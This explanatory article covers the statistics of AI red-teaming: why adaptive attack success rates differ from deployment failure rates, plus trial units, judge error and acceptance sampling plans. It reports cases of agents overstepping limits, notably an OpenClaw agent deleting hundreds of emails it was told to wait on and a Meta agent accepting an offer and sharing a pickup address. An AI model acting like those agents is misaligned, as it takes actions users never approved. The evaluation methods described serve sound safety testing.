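# Sampling and statistical inference for adaptive red-team testing of AI systems

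## What can failures found by a red team be evidence of?

Red-teaming is the practice of searching a system for failures on purpose. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel of 1812, a tabletop war game in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Computer security adopted the term much later, and AI developers later still. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines the AI version as organized testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of AI developers. The testers may be people or other AI models.

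For a statistician, the important thing about a red team is how it picks its tests. A benchmark gives every system the same fixed set of test inputs, usually with automatic scoring. A red team tests adaptively, which means that the choice of the next case, or the decision to stop, depends on the results so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this adaptability as a key advantage of red-teaming, since testers can design inputs for the particular system. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) automated the process. One model writes a test, the target responds, and a third model judges the result. The system stores the score in a memory, which it uses to direct the next test towards kinds of risk that have already produced failures. It found more failures than a replay of fixed prompts on every target where the researchers could compare the two. They add that their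 results describe what the search discovers and do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment.

Estimating how often a system fails requires sampling from the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs and situations that the system meets in actual use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, includes both evidence that failures can occur and an estimate of how often they do. One part scores the models on conversations that OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly, and OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent average traffic. For another part, OpenAI drew uniformly from past text conversations of ChatGPT users who allow such use of their data, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and graded the replies automatically. From that sample, it estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation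 turns would violate its harassment policy.

For decades, software engineers have separated two kinds of testing, which *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) calls debug testing and acceptance testing. Debug testing favours hard and suspicious cases so that developers can repair the failures they find. In acceptance testing, testers treat the system as if it were already in use and assess whether the evidence supports a stated claim about the remaining risk. The same campaign can serve both purposes, but only if its sampling plan and calculation are designed to do so.

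### The statistical vocabulary

Our example is an invented office assistant that runs on a language model, reads a user's mailbox, drafts e-mails and can send them. Its one requirement is that it must not send an e-mail until the user has confirmed that e-mail. Real products work under similar rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports unauthorized external communication at a rate of 1.4% in deliberately adversarial office tasks where the model had instructions about when to ask for approval. All figures about the invented assistant are for illustration.

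A population is the whole set of cases that a claim is about. The prevalence of a failure is its probability for a case drawn at random from a stated distribution. Suppose the assistant handles 200,000 requests a month that could end in an e-mail, and 100 of them end in an e-mail that the user never confirmed. The prevalence of this failure is then 0.05%. In practice nobody knows the number of failures, which is why people test. Now suppose that 4,000 of the requests concern very long e-mail threads, and that 80 of the 100 failures are among them. For the same assistant, the prevalence in the population of long-thread requests is 2%, forty times as high.

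In a random sample, chance picks the cases, with probabilities that the tester knows. A tester who randomly draws 1,000 of the month's requests should expect 0.5 failures on average, so usually none and sometimes one. A colleague who suspects that failures are more common in long threads, and takes all 1,000 cases from those, should expect 20. Even if both count their failures perfectly, only the count from the random sample, multiplied by 200, estimates the month's total.

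Trials are independent when the result of one does not change the chances of another. At a failure rate of 1%, 100 independent trials will all pass with probability 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If the 100 trials are instead ten requests in ten wordings each, and all wordings of a request pass or fail together, there are only ten independent trials, and the probability of seeing no failures rises to about 90%. The inference therefore depends on what counts as one trial (the trial unit), and published figures can be ambiguous about this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four bad cases among 328 prompts, or 1.2% per prompt. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of bad responses, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response,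 which is the rate a user would experience. For adaptive work, Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert, each chosen in light of the last, as a single trial.

A confidence bound uses a finite sample to set a limit on the unknown failure rate. Suppose 520 independent random cases produce no failure. If the true rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)⁵²⁰. Setting that equal to 5% and solving gives p = 0.57%, or about one in 174. Any higher rate would produce no failures in 520 cases less than 5% of the time, so 0.57% is the 95% upper bound. This bound applies to the rate in the distribution that supplied the cases. As Kaur points out, it puts no limit on the rate in use without some further assumption linking the test cases to real use, because the failures could be concentrated in kinds of input that the test rarely samples but users send every day.

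A test can also be wrong in two ways. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit of an AI system as a hypothesis test with a false positive rate (false alarms, in a search for defects) and a false negative rate (missed defects). Suppose the firm fixes a simple acceptance plan in advance, which is to draw 300 random requests and reject the assistant if any of them fails. An assistant with a failure rate of 1%, which the firm considers intolerable, passes with probability 0.99 to the power of 300, about 5%. An assistant with a rate of 0.1%, which the firm would gladly accept, fails the test 26% of the time. Allowing one failure would reduce false alarms but let more bad assistants pass, and reducing both error rates requires a larger sample.

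### Four questions for one failure report

A tester forwards the assistant an e-mail thread in which a colleague has written "fine, send it", and asks for a summary of the open points. The assistant e-mails the supplier without asking the tester to confirm. The tester resets everything and repeats the identical request ten times, and the assistant sends the e-mail without confirmation in seven of them. People will want to use these results to judge whether a failure exists, how far its cause extends, how often it would occur in use, and how much effort it takes to find.

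The red team's findings disprove the claim that the assistant never sends without confirmation. A single counterexample is enough, provided that the assistant ran in its proper configuration and the tester read the log correctly. Kaur quantifies the strength of this evidence by comparing the hypothesis that a system can produce a given failure under some form of questioning with the hypothesis that it cannot. If the testing procedure would wrongly report a reproduced failure with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can produce it by 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 1%. A clean benchmark result barely changes those odds, since a rare failure would probably not have appeared anyway.

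The ten repetitions don't show how widely the failure occurs, because they hold everything fixed. The colleague's phrase, the length of the thread, or the supplier being in copy may have triggered the e-mail, and all three were present every time. The report would have been the same whether the failure occurs only with one odd phrase or with every forwarded thread.

Seven in ten is the failure frequency for this single input. Estimating the frequency in use also requires knowing how often users make similar requests. The two frequencies can differ enormously. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.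 A bug report alone doesn't show how often the fault will cause failures in use.

A failure can even count in the system's favour, depending on the trials behind it. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a benchmark of 520 independent prompts: a failure rate of 1%, which predicts about five failures, and a rate of 0.5%, which predicts about two or three. Finding exactly one failure favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven. So a report of one failure is weak evidence about frequency unless we also know how many cases were tested and how they were chosen.

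The effort needed to find a failure depends on the searcher as much as on the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools among the things that change what a red team finds. Some developers therefore report results for a stated number of attempts. In a test of planted malicious instructions, OpenAI estimates an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor. A lone failure report includes no such estimate. Suppose the tester hit on the supplier e-mail at the 31st probe. Even if all the probes had been independent and equally good, which they were not, the 95% interval for the chance of success per probe would run from one in 1,200 to one in nine. The next tester might need far less effort or far more.

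### Failure, failure mode, root cause, systemic defect

Much of the confusion between the four questions comes from using "bug" or "vulnerability" for several different things. A failure is one output or action that breaks a stated requirement, as scored by a stated rule. The judge, the person or model that applies the rule, can be wrong, so Zhao separates an actual failure from the judgement about it. A failure mode is a definable class of cases on which the system fails more often than a stated limit. A root cause is the property of the system or its setting whose removal would stop a class of failures. A systemic defect is a lasting root cause that produces failures across a class of cases, beyond the one already found.

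A failure can be well established while its cause remains unknown. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. It deleted hundreds. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the same workflow had behaved well on a small test inbox for weeks. Yue suspected that her real inbox was so large that the software had compressed the conversation and lost her instruction. She had also deleted every "be proactive" setting she could find, but acknowledged that she might have missed one. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces the agent's output, which stated that it remembered the rule and had broken it. Nobody disputes the failure, but there are two possible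 causes, and the agent's output does not settle which was responsible. Investigators could decide between them by removing one at a time and seeing whether the deletions stop.

Three further cases, all invented for the office assistant, put the definitions under some strain.

In the first, the assistant sends an unconfirmed e-mail once, and a thousand repetitions of the same request produce no second one. This can happen because language models generate text partly by chance. The e-mail is a failure, but whether it belongs to a failure mode depends on the stated limit. A rate of one in a thousand exceeds a limit of one in ten thousand but is within a limit of one in a hundred. Testers tend to underestimate how strong a claim "one-off" is. If the request really fails 30% of the time, three repetitions will still all be clean with probability 34%, so three reruns are weak evidence that a failure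 was a one-off. A one-off failure is also not necessarily harmless, since a chance of one in a thousand on every request would mean 200 unconfirmed e-mails a month. If a lasting property of the assistant causes these rare failures, it is a systemic defect by the definition above, even though no single case would look like one.

Next, suppose the developers added the confirmation step to the mail tool but forgot the calendar tool, which sends its own note when a user declines a meeting on behalf of somebody else. Every such request fails. There are ten a month, so the prevalence is 0.005%. The failure mode is sharp and the root cause is a missing check. The defect is systemic, though not widespread, because it persists and affects every request in the class. These requests may also become more common once somebody who profits from the failure learns how to provoke it.

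The last case is a fault in the test set-up. If the test software logged drafts as sent mail, the judge was mistaken and there was no failure. If the testers had left a permission on "always allow", the agent did send an e-mail without confirmation, but the user had waived confirmation in that configuration, so the root cause lies in the test. After fixing the fault, the testers have to run the affected probes again. Such faults also affect published results. OpenAI revised its health scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after finding a misconfigured evaluation. But if a tester can misread a setting, customers can too, and then the confusing prompt is itself a root cause in the product. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* describes a reviewer whose Meta agent accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. He had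 set the permission to "Always" and believed that the agent would still ask him about offers. Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls and promised a clearer prompt.

### Twelve failures in 400 probes

The supplier e-mail was one find in a longer campaign, which is also invented. A red team sends the office assistant 400 adaptive probes, not counting pure repetitions, each in a fresh conversation. Any e-mail in the mail server's log without a matching confirmation counts as a failure. The campaign produces 12 failures. Nine of them are one early find, the forwarded thread with a colleague's approval in it, and eight variations on it, because once it had worked, the team tried it with other colleagues, phrases and recipients. The remaining three have no obvious connection with it or with one another.

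The manager who decides on the release could draw opposite conclusions from this sheet. Twelve failures in 400 attempts give an attack success rate (the share of attempts that produced a failure) of 3%, and a spreadsheet will calculate a 95% interval of roughly 1.6% to 5.2%. Applied to 200,000 requests a month, 3% would mean 6,000 unconfirmed e-mails, and the manager would stop the release. Under pressure to ship, the manager might instead reason that nine of the failures are one problem, so there are only four problems, which the developers can fix by Friday, and that the 388 clean probes show that the rest works.

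Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish a descriptive statement, which summarizes the tests that were run, from an inferential claim, which reaches beyond them. It is a true descriptive statement that 12 of these 400 probes ended in an unconfirmed e-mail. Everything the manager wants to say is inferential: that users will see a failure rate of 3%, that four causes account for the 12 failures, that a repair will remove each cause and any other failures it produces, and that the 388 clean probes show the system will handle untried requests correctly.

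## Why is the share of successful attacks not a failure rate?

Suppose all of the office assistant's failures come from one defect that affects one request in 1,000, and the assistant fails on half of those requests. Its failure rate in use is then 0.05%. A tester who draws 400 requests at random should expect 0.2 failures and has an 82% chance of seeing none.

When red-teamers choose their own probes, the attack success rate depends on what they do after finding a failure. For example, one red-teamer with 400 probes sees her first failure at probe 100 and uses the other 300 on the same kind of request. About 150 of those also fail, so she reports a rate of 151 in 400, or 38%. A colleague working separately also sees his first failure at probe 100, but he reproduces it three times and then uses his remaining probes elsewhere without finding anything. He reports four in 400, or 1%. Both found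 the same defect in the same assistant at the same point, but her rate is 38 times his because she used more probes on that defect.

A larger budget would not bring either tester's rate to 0.05%. With 4,000 probes, her rate would rise to about 49% and his would fall to 0.1%, and his would keep falling for as long as he found nothing more. Confidence intervals don't help either, because they account for chance in independent draws from a fixed population, and neither tester made such draws. The usual 95% interval runs from about 33% to 43% for her result and from 0.3% to 2.5% for his, and neither interval contains the true rate.

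The failure rate in use averages the failure rates for each kind of request, weighted by how often users send that kind. The attack success rate averages the same failure rates, but weights them by how often the tester chose each kind. She gave 75% of the weight to requests that make up 0.1% of use. Replacing her weights with the users' is sometimes possible, but it requires information that an ordinary red-team log lacks.

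### How the search shapes the sample

The CART experiments show how large this effect can be with real models. Zhang and colleagues kept one target, the language model Kimi K2.6, and used seven other models to write the tests and judge the results, in all 49 combinations of writer and judge. The target's measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. When the researchers sent stored prompts without adapting them, the rates with the same seven judges were between 0% and 5.5%.

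The choice of test writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation between combinations, the choice of judge for 5.6%, and the particular pairing for the remaining 20.5%. Each combination ran only once, so that 20.5% also includes any variation between repeated runs of the same pair.

CART's sample is so far from random because of how the program selects categories. It counts tests and failures in each of 12 categories of risk. When it chooses a category by these counts, it draws a random number for each one from a probability distribution based on that category's record, then picks the category with the highest number. This method, Thompson sampling, favours categories with many failures but still gives those with few tests a chance. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered each category once, and the first failure came at test 13. Of the remaining 87 tests, 58 went to the two weakest categories.

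In their main comparison of seven targets, Zhang and colleagues used the same test writer and judge throughout, with 1,000 tests per run on text cases and 3,200 on cases with tools. That removes one source of unfairness, but the search still explores different areas on different targets. On the tool cases, most of the tests and most of the failures were in a single category. The researchers call the resulting chart a prioritised map of vulnerabilities.

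They also checked how stable the rates were. With GPT-5.5 writing the tests, the cumulative failure rate moved by no more than 1.5 percentage points under any judge between case 225 and case 285, the last. They took this as a sign that the estimates had settled, but the final rates for the same target ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% depending on the judge. A steady rate shows that the search has stopped changing much, which also happens when the red-teamer stays with one kind of request.

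Retesting only the prompts that failed earlier can also make a useless repair look effective. Suppose each of 400 prompts makes the assistant fail 3% of the time (again, invented figures), so about 12 fail in a single run. If the developers rerun only those 12 on an unchanged assistant, they should expect 0.36 failures and could report a 97% improvement. Those 12 are on the list because they happened to fail once, and each still has only a 3% chance of failing again.

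### What counts as one trial

Kaur counts a hundred linked probes as one trial because the expert writes each probe in response to what happened in the earlier ones. If probe 10 had happened to pass, the next 90 might have been about something else. The expert's hundred results are therefore a single draw from all the campaigns she could have run. A second trial requires a fresh start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Counting the probes separately multiplies the sample size by the number of probes in the campaign, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the calculation in their own favour.

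Suppose five testers work separately, send 400 probes each, and two of them find the assistant's defect. The sample size is five, although the log contains 2,000 probes. The result estimates the chance that a 400-probe campaign of this kind finds the defect, with a 95% interval from 5% to 85%.

A milder form of dependence occurs in fixed test sets that contain several versions of each request. Here statisticians have a standard correction, the design effect:

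design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the average number of results per group and ρ is the correlation within a group, which is 0 if two results from the same group are no more alike than any other two and 1 if all results in a group always agree. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the firm tests the assistant on 40 requests in ten wordings each, with an invented correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 400 results carry about as much information as 108 independent ones, so the confidence interval is nearly twice as wide as it would be for 400 independent results. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Kaur calculates that with groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of results.

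The correction is an approximation, and Kaur warns against entering an effective sample size into an exact binomial formula. A beta-binomial model handles the dependence more directly by allowing each group its own failure rate. Neither method removes the bias from adaptive sampling, because widening the interval around 38% does not move its centre. The correction formula also treats group sizes as fixed, but the red team in the 400-probe campaign wrote its eight variations on the forwarded thread because the original had worked.

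The measured rate depends on whether a trial is a prompt or a response. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports four bad cases among 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% with prompts as the unit. If one bad response out of five was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could contain between four and 20 bad responses among the 1,640, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses in one flagged case were bad, which is strong clustering given how few were bad overall.

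### Attempts per prompt

An attack success rate is often the share of harmful requests that produced at least one bad response over several attempts, rather than the share of attempts that did. If each response is bad with probability p, and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one bad response in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At p = 1% and K = 392, this is 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for a rival. Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each prompt with their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but generated only one response to each prompt with the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

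They also tested repetition without any special method. They took 160 prompts from another study, sampled 50 responses to each unaltered prompt from Llama 2 7B Chat, and got at least one success on 83% of the prompts. In that other study, the best specialised method scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The comparison is approximate because the judges were not identical, but it suggests that much of the specialised methods' apparent skill was repetition.

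The number of attempts per request can change which of two assistants looks safer. Suppose assistant A has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request, while assistant B always fails on 3% of requests and never on the rest. With one attempt per request, A looks safer, at 2% against 3%. With 50 attempts, A fails at least once on 64% of requests, and B still fails on only 3%, so B is the better choice for someone worried about a persistent attacker. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, recommends reporting how the success probability varies between prompts, since this determines the rate for any number of attempts.

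Measuring that variation requires many responses to the same prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, took 90 prompts from 18 categories of a safety benchmark and sampled each up to 100 times on four models. The prompts stayed fixed, so this was not an adaptive search. On a conventional test with three responses per prompt, two of the models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B, had scored 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 responses per prompt, 7.8% of GPT-OSS's responses and 19.5% of Gemma's failed. Broadwater concludes that testing with few responses per prompt hides differences in reliability.

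But the number of samples cannot explain the whole gap. More samples make an average more precise, but they don't push it up or down. Applying the conventional test's scoring rule to Broadwater's counts gives Gemma about 0.88, so three responses per prompt should also have given roughly 0.88. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large across 270 responses, so the two measurements probably also differed in some other way.

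The comparison depends just as heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content, or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater multiplies the last row by 100,000 queries to get about 19,500 expected failures for Gemma. This estimate holds only if the queries resemble the 90 benchmark prompts, and Broadwater describes the estimates as applying only under the tested conditions. Sampling the same prompts more often does not remove this limitation. If the correlation within a prompt were 0.5 (an illustrative value), the design effect would be 50.5, and 9,000 responses would provide about as much information about other prompts of this kind as 178 independent responses.

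### When the search finds the judge's mistakes

So far the judge has mostly been right. Suppose now that it recognises a share TPR (the true positive rate) of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR (the false positive rate) of acceptable outputs. If the true failure rate is α, the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

When failures are rare, most of the outputs a judge flags are false alarms. If an assistant fails on 0.05% of outputs, a judge that catches every failure and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs would flag about 1.05% of all outputs. About 19 in 20 of those flags would be false.

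Adaptive testing can run into a judge's mistakes more often than random testing does, because a mistaken flag attracts further probes just as a correct one does. Suppose the red team stops using the mail server's log and has a language model judge the assistant's closing message instead. When the assistant only saves a draft but writes that the supplier e-mail is "taken care of", the judge wrongly flags the e-mail as sent half of the time. An automated search that first elicits this wording at probe 100 and keeps eliciting it will produce an attack success rate of 38%, even though the assistant has sent no e-mails.

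Researchers disagree on how well judges perform under these conditions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human audit in which leading model judges did no better on average than a coin flip on the kinds of output adversarial tests produce. It also found that judge errors may explain some reported gains in attack success. In the CART audit, by contrast, six language models reviewed all 282 verdicts from one run and agreed with 98.9% of them. But these reviewers may share the original judge's blind spots, and they were shown its verdict after making their own assessments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The human audit is better evidence on whether verdicts are correct, although it covers only particular attacks and models. The office assistant's requirement mostly avoids this problem, since evaluators can settle each case from the logs.

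### When two systems can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability of attack success, which would exist even if nobody had measured it. Its definition has to specify what counts as success, the distribution of attack goals the tester draws from, and the conditions the attacker works under, including whether the attacks were developed on the target itself or on another system. It also has to specify how several attempts at one goal combine into a single result.

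To compare two systems, the two probabilities must first be worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence. Comparing success within one attempt to success within 392 fails this requirement, however large the sample. The reported rates must also measure those probabilities accurately, which is measurement validity. Poorly chosen prompts can undermine it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about a system's safety.

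Attack success rates for two systems may not be comparable even when the same judge scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems fail half of the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable outputs, so the expected attack success rate is 46%. For the second system, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the expected rate is 60%. They also cite published results in which the choice of judge reversed the order of two models. The attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

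A firm can fairly compare two versions of the office assistant by attack success rate if it tests both with the same goals, definition of failure, access and number of attempts. The judge's error rates must also be equal on both versions, or the firm must correct for its errors, so the firm should check the judge against human labels on outputs from each version separately. It also needs enough independent trials. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of 520 prompts would detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% only 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,679 prompts for each version.

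Adaptive campaigns can also support a comparison between versions, provided that each campaign starts afresh on its own version and counts as one trial. Replaying attacks that a team developed against the old version would favour the new one. The campaigns measure how readily this kind of red team breaks each version, not how often the version fails in use. A high rate alone doesn't make a version unacceptable either. As Kaur points out, a procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence about whether a given system is safe.

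Such comparisons take many campaigns. Suppose the firm runs ten separate campaigns on each version, and eight succeed against the old version but only three against the new one. If the two versions were equally easy to break, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would still occur about 7% of the time.

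## How does acceptance sampling work, and what of it holds for an AI system?

An attack success rate depends on how the red team searches, so a firm cannot use it to decide whether an assistant's failure rate in use stays within a stated limit. Industry makes such decisions by acceptance sampling, which tests a random sample and applies a decision rule fixed in advance. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a method in 1929. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* describes an early large-scale use, the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroyed it, so the military could not test them all, but shipping them untested risked malfunctions in battle.

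The military's tables became a standard, MIL-STD-105. The Department of Defense published the last edition, *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), and cancelled the standard in 1995. ASTM (2018), a standards organisation, preserves most of the text for industries that still use it. ISO 2859 and ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 contain similar tables for civilian use.

A lot is a collection of items that are accepted or rejected together. The Department of Defense asks that they be of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. An inspector draws n items at random and accepts the lot if no more than c are defective. As NIST points out, the purpose is to decide whether to accept the lot, not to estimate its quality.

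### Two plans with the same consumer's risk

To choose n and c, the producer and the buyer first agree on two failure rates. The acceptable quality level is a rate the buyer will routinely tolerate, and the rejectable quality level is a higher rate at which the buyer wants lots rejected. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a lot at the acceptable level, and the consumer's risk is the probability of accepting one at the rejectable level. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values of 1% to 20% for both risks.

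If the true failure rate is p, the probability that a plan accepts is

P(accept) = Σ [n! / (d!(n − d)!)] × pᵈ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed over d = 0, 1, …, c.

Here d is a possible number of failures in the sample. The term in square brackets is the number of ways d failures can fall among n cases, and the remaining factors give the probability of each. The operating characteristic curve plots P(accept) against p and shows how well a plan separates good lots from bad ones.

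With 0.1% as the acceptable level and 1% as the rejectable one, the firm's simple plan for the office assistant was to draw 300 requests and allow no failures, though 299 are enough to keep the consumer's risk at 5%. The firm could instead draw 628 requests and allow up to two failures. At a true rate of 1%, a sample of 628 contains no failures with probability 0.18%, one with probability 1.15% and two with probability 3.65%, so the assistant passes 4.98% of the time. The table gives the probability of acceptance for both plans and for one in between.

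| True failure rate | n = 299, c = 0 | n = 473, c = 1 | n = 628, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

All three plans have the same consumer's risk, but the producer's risk falls from 26% to about 3% as the sample grows. By running 329 more cases, the firm rejects far fewer good versions. However, an assistant with a rate of 0.5% is also more likely to pass under the 628-case plan, where it passes 39% of the time. If the firm would regret releasing such an assistant, it should set a lower rejectable level.

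NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* states the general problem as two equations, one for each risk, with n and c as the unknowns. The equations have no simple direct solution, so a program searches for one. It can start with c = 0, find the smallest n that keeps the consumer's risk within its limit, and move on to the next c if the producer's risk is too high. With a limit of 5% on both risks, the search stops at c = 2 for the office assistant. Other plans draw a second sample when the first is inconclusive, or decide after each case whether to stop, as in Abraham Wald's sequential test. These plans usually need fewer cases on average.

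Choosing a plan by its acceptable level alone can leave the buyer with little protection. In the 1989 tables, the smallest sample for an acceptable level of 0.1% is 125 items. If a plan with that sample size allows no failures, a lot with a failure rate of 1% passes 28% of the time. The Department of Defense therefore advises buyers of an isolated lot to choose a plan by its rejectable level, and provides separate tables for consumer's risks of 5% and 10%.

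### Sample sizes when no failure is allowed

With c = 0, the formula shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that all n cases pass. Setting this equal to the consumer's risk β and taking logarithms gives

n = ln β / ln(1 − p).

For β = 5% and p = 1%, this is 298.1, which rounds up to 299. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. Conversely, n cases without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, which is known as the rule of three.

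| Rejectable failure rate | Unconfirmed e-mails a month at that rate (invented) | Cases needed with c = 0 | Cases needed with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 299 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 2,995 | about 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 29,956 | about 63,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in the rate requires ten times as many cases. If a person needs two minutes to check a case, 299 cases take about 10 hours and 29,956 cases take about 1,000 hours.

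Public AI benchmarks are too small for the lower rows. Kaur calculates that a system with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark 73.1% of the time. The largest prompt set Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, and zero failures on it would give an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe outputs with a probability of one in a million, for which a zero-failure plan would need about three million cases. Its method instead predicts, for each prompt, how many outputs a model will generate before the first unsafe one.

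Zero-failure plans are popular because they are short and easy to explain. SAE's aerospace guideline *Statistical Product Acceptance Requirements Using Attribute or Variable Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans* draws on a published collection of them. A firm that uses one for an AI system should expect to reject good versions often, unless their failure rate is far below the limit. To pass 95% of the time on 299 cases, the office assistant would need a failure rate of about 0.017%, one fifty-eighth of the limit.

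### A finite lot or the process that made it

The binomial formula treats each case as a new draw from a process that can produce cases without limit, but a buyer with a single crate of parts wants to know about that crate. Puntel's (1995) thesis, *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, therefore distinguishes two operating characteristic curves. The Type B curve uses the binomial formula for sampling from a process, while the Type A curve is for sampling from an isolated lot and uses the hypergeometric formula, which adjusts for having one fewer unexamined item after each inspection.

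Suppose an agent has drafted 500 e-mails overnight and five of them break a rule. An inspector who checks 225 at random has just under a 5% chance of missing all five. The process formula would require 299 checks. The difference grows as the inspector checks more of the batch. If the inspector reads all 500 without making mistakes and finds no violations, the batch is certain to be clean, but the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate is still 0.6%.

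For an unreleased model version, the right subject of inference is the process that generates outputs, because the version can produce an unlimited number of them and the firm is deciding about ones that do not exist yet. Its testers have to run the version on requests drawn at random from past use, and the result applies to future use only as far as future requests resemble past ones.

A firm that wants to know what happened in a window of logged traffic can treat that window as a finite lot. If 2,995 random requests from September's 200,000 are clean, the firm can be 95% confident that the month contained fewer than about 200 failures. To draw conclusions about October, it has to treat September as a sample from a process and assume that the process has stayed the same. A program could check the assistant's confirmation rule by comparing every sent e-mail with the log of confirmations,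 so that check would need no sampling. Sampling becomes worthwhile when somebody has to read each case, for example to judge whether a user's "sounds good" referred to the e-mail that was sent.

A batch of agent output awaiting release is also a finite lot, and the part that nobody has read matters most. *Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) points out that ISO 2859-2, the part of the ISO standard for isolated lots, limits the consumer's risk for the whole lot, including the sample. If a batch of 100 drafts contains one bad draft and the inspector reads 50 of the others, the failure rate is 1% for the whole batch but 2% for the unread drafts. The paper is about tests that destroy the item, but the same arithmetic applies when a reviewer has corrected every bad draft in the sample.

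### What corresponds to what

tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a software engineer's blog post, proposes using these plans for the work of AI agents. It cites a study of code changes that agents had proposed to popular open-source projects, 61% of which had no recorded review. The post offers a proposal and no data of its own. The table extends its mapping to a model version and to logged traffic.

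| Factory | Model version before release | Window of logged traffic | Batch of agent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One response to one randomly drawn request | One logged request and its outcome | One e-mail, summary or code change |
| Lot | Everything the version would produce in use | All requests in the window | All items from one workflow in one period |
| Inspector | Log check, model judge or human | The same | Human reviewer, perhaps after automatic checks |
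| Defect | A failure in a test | A failure that has reached somebody | A failure that can still be stopped |
| Rectification | A new version | Finding the other failures and telling those affected | Correcting or discarding the bad items |

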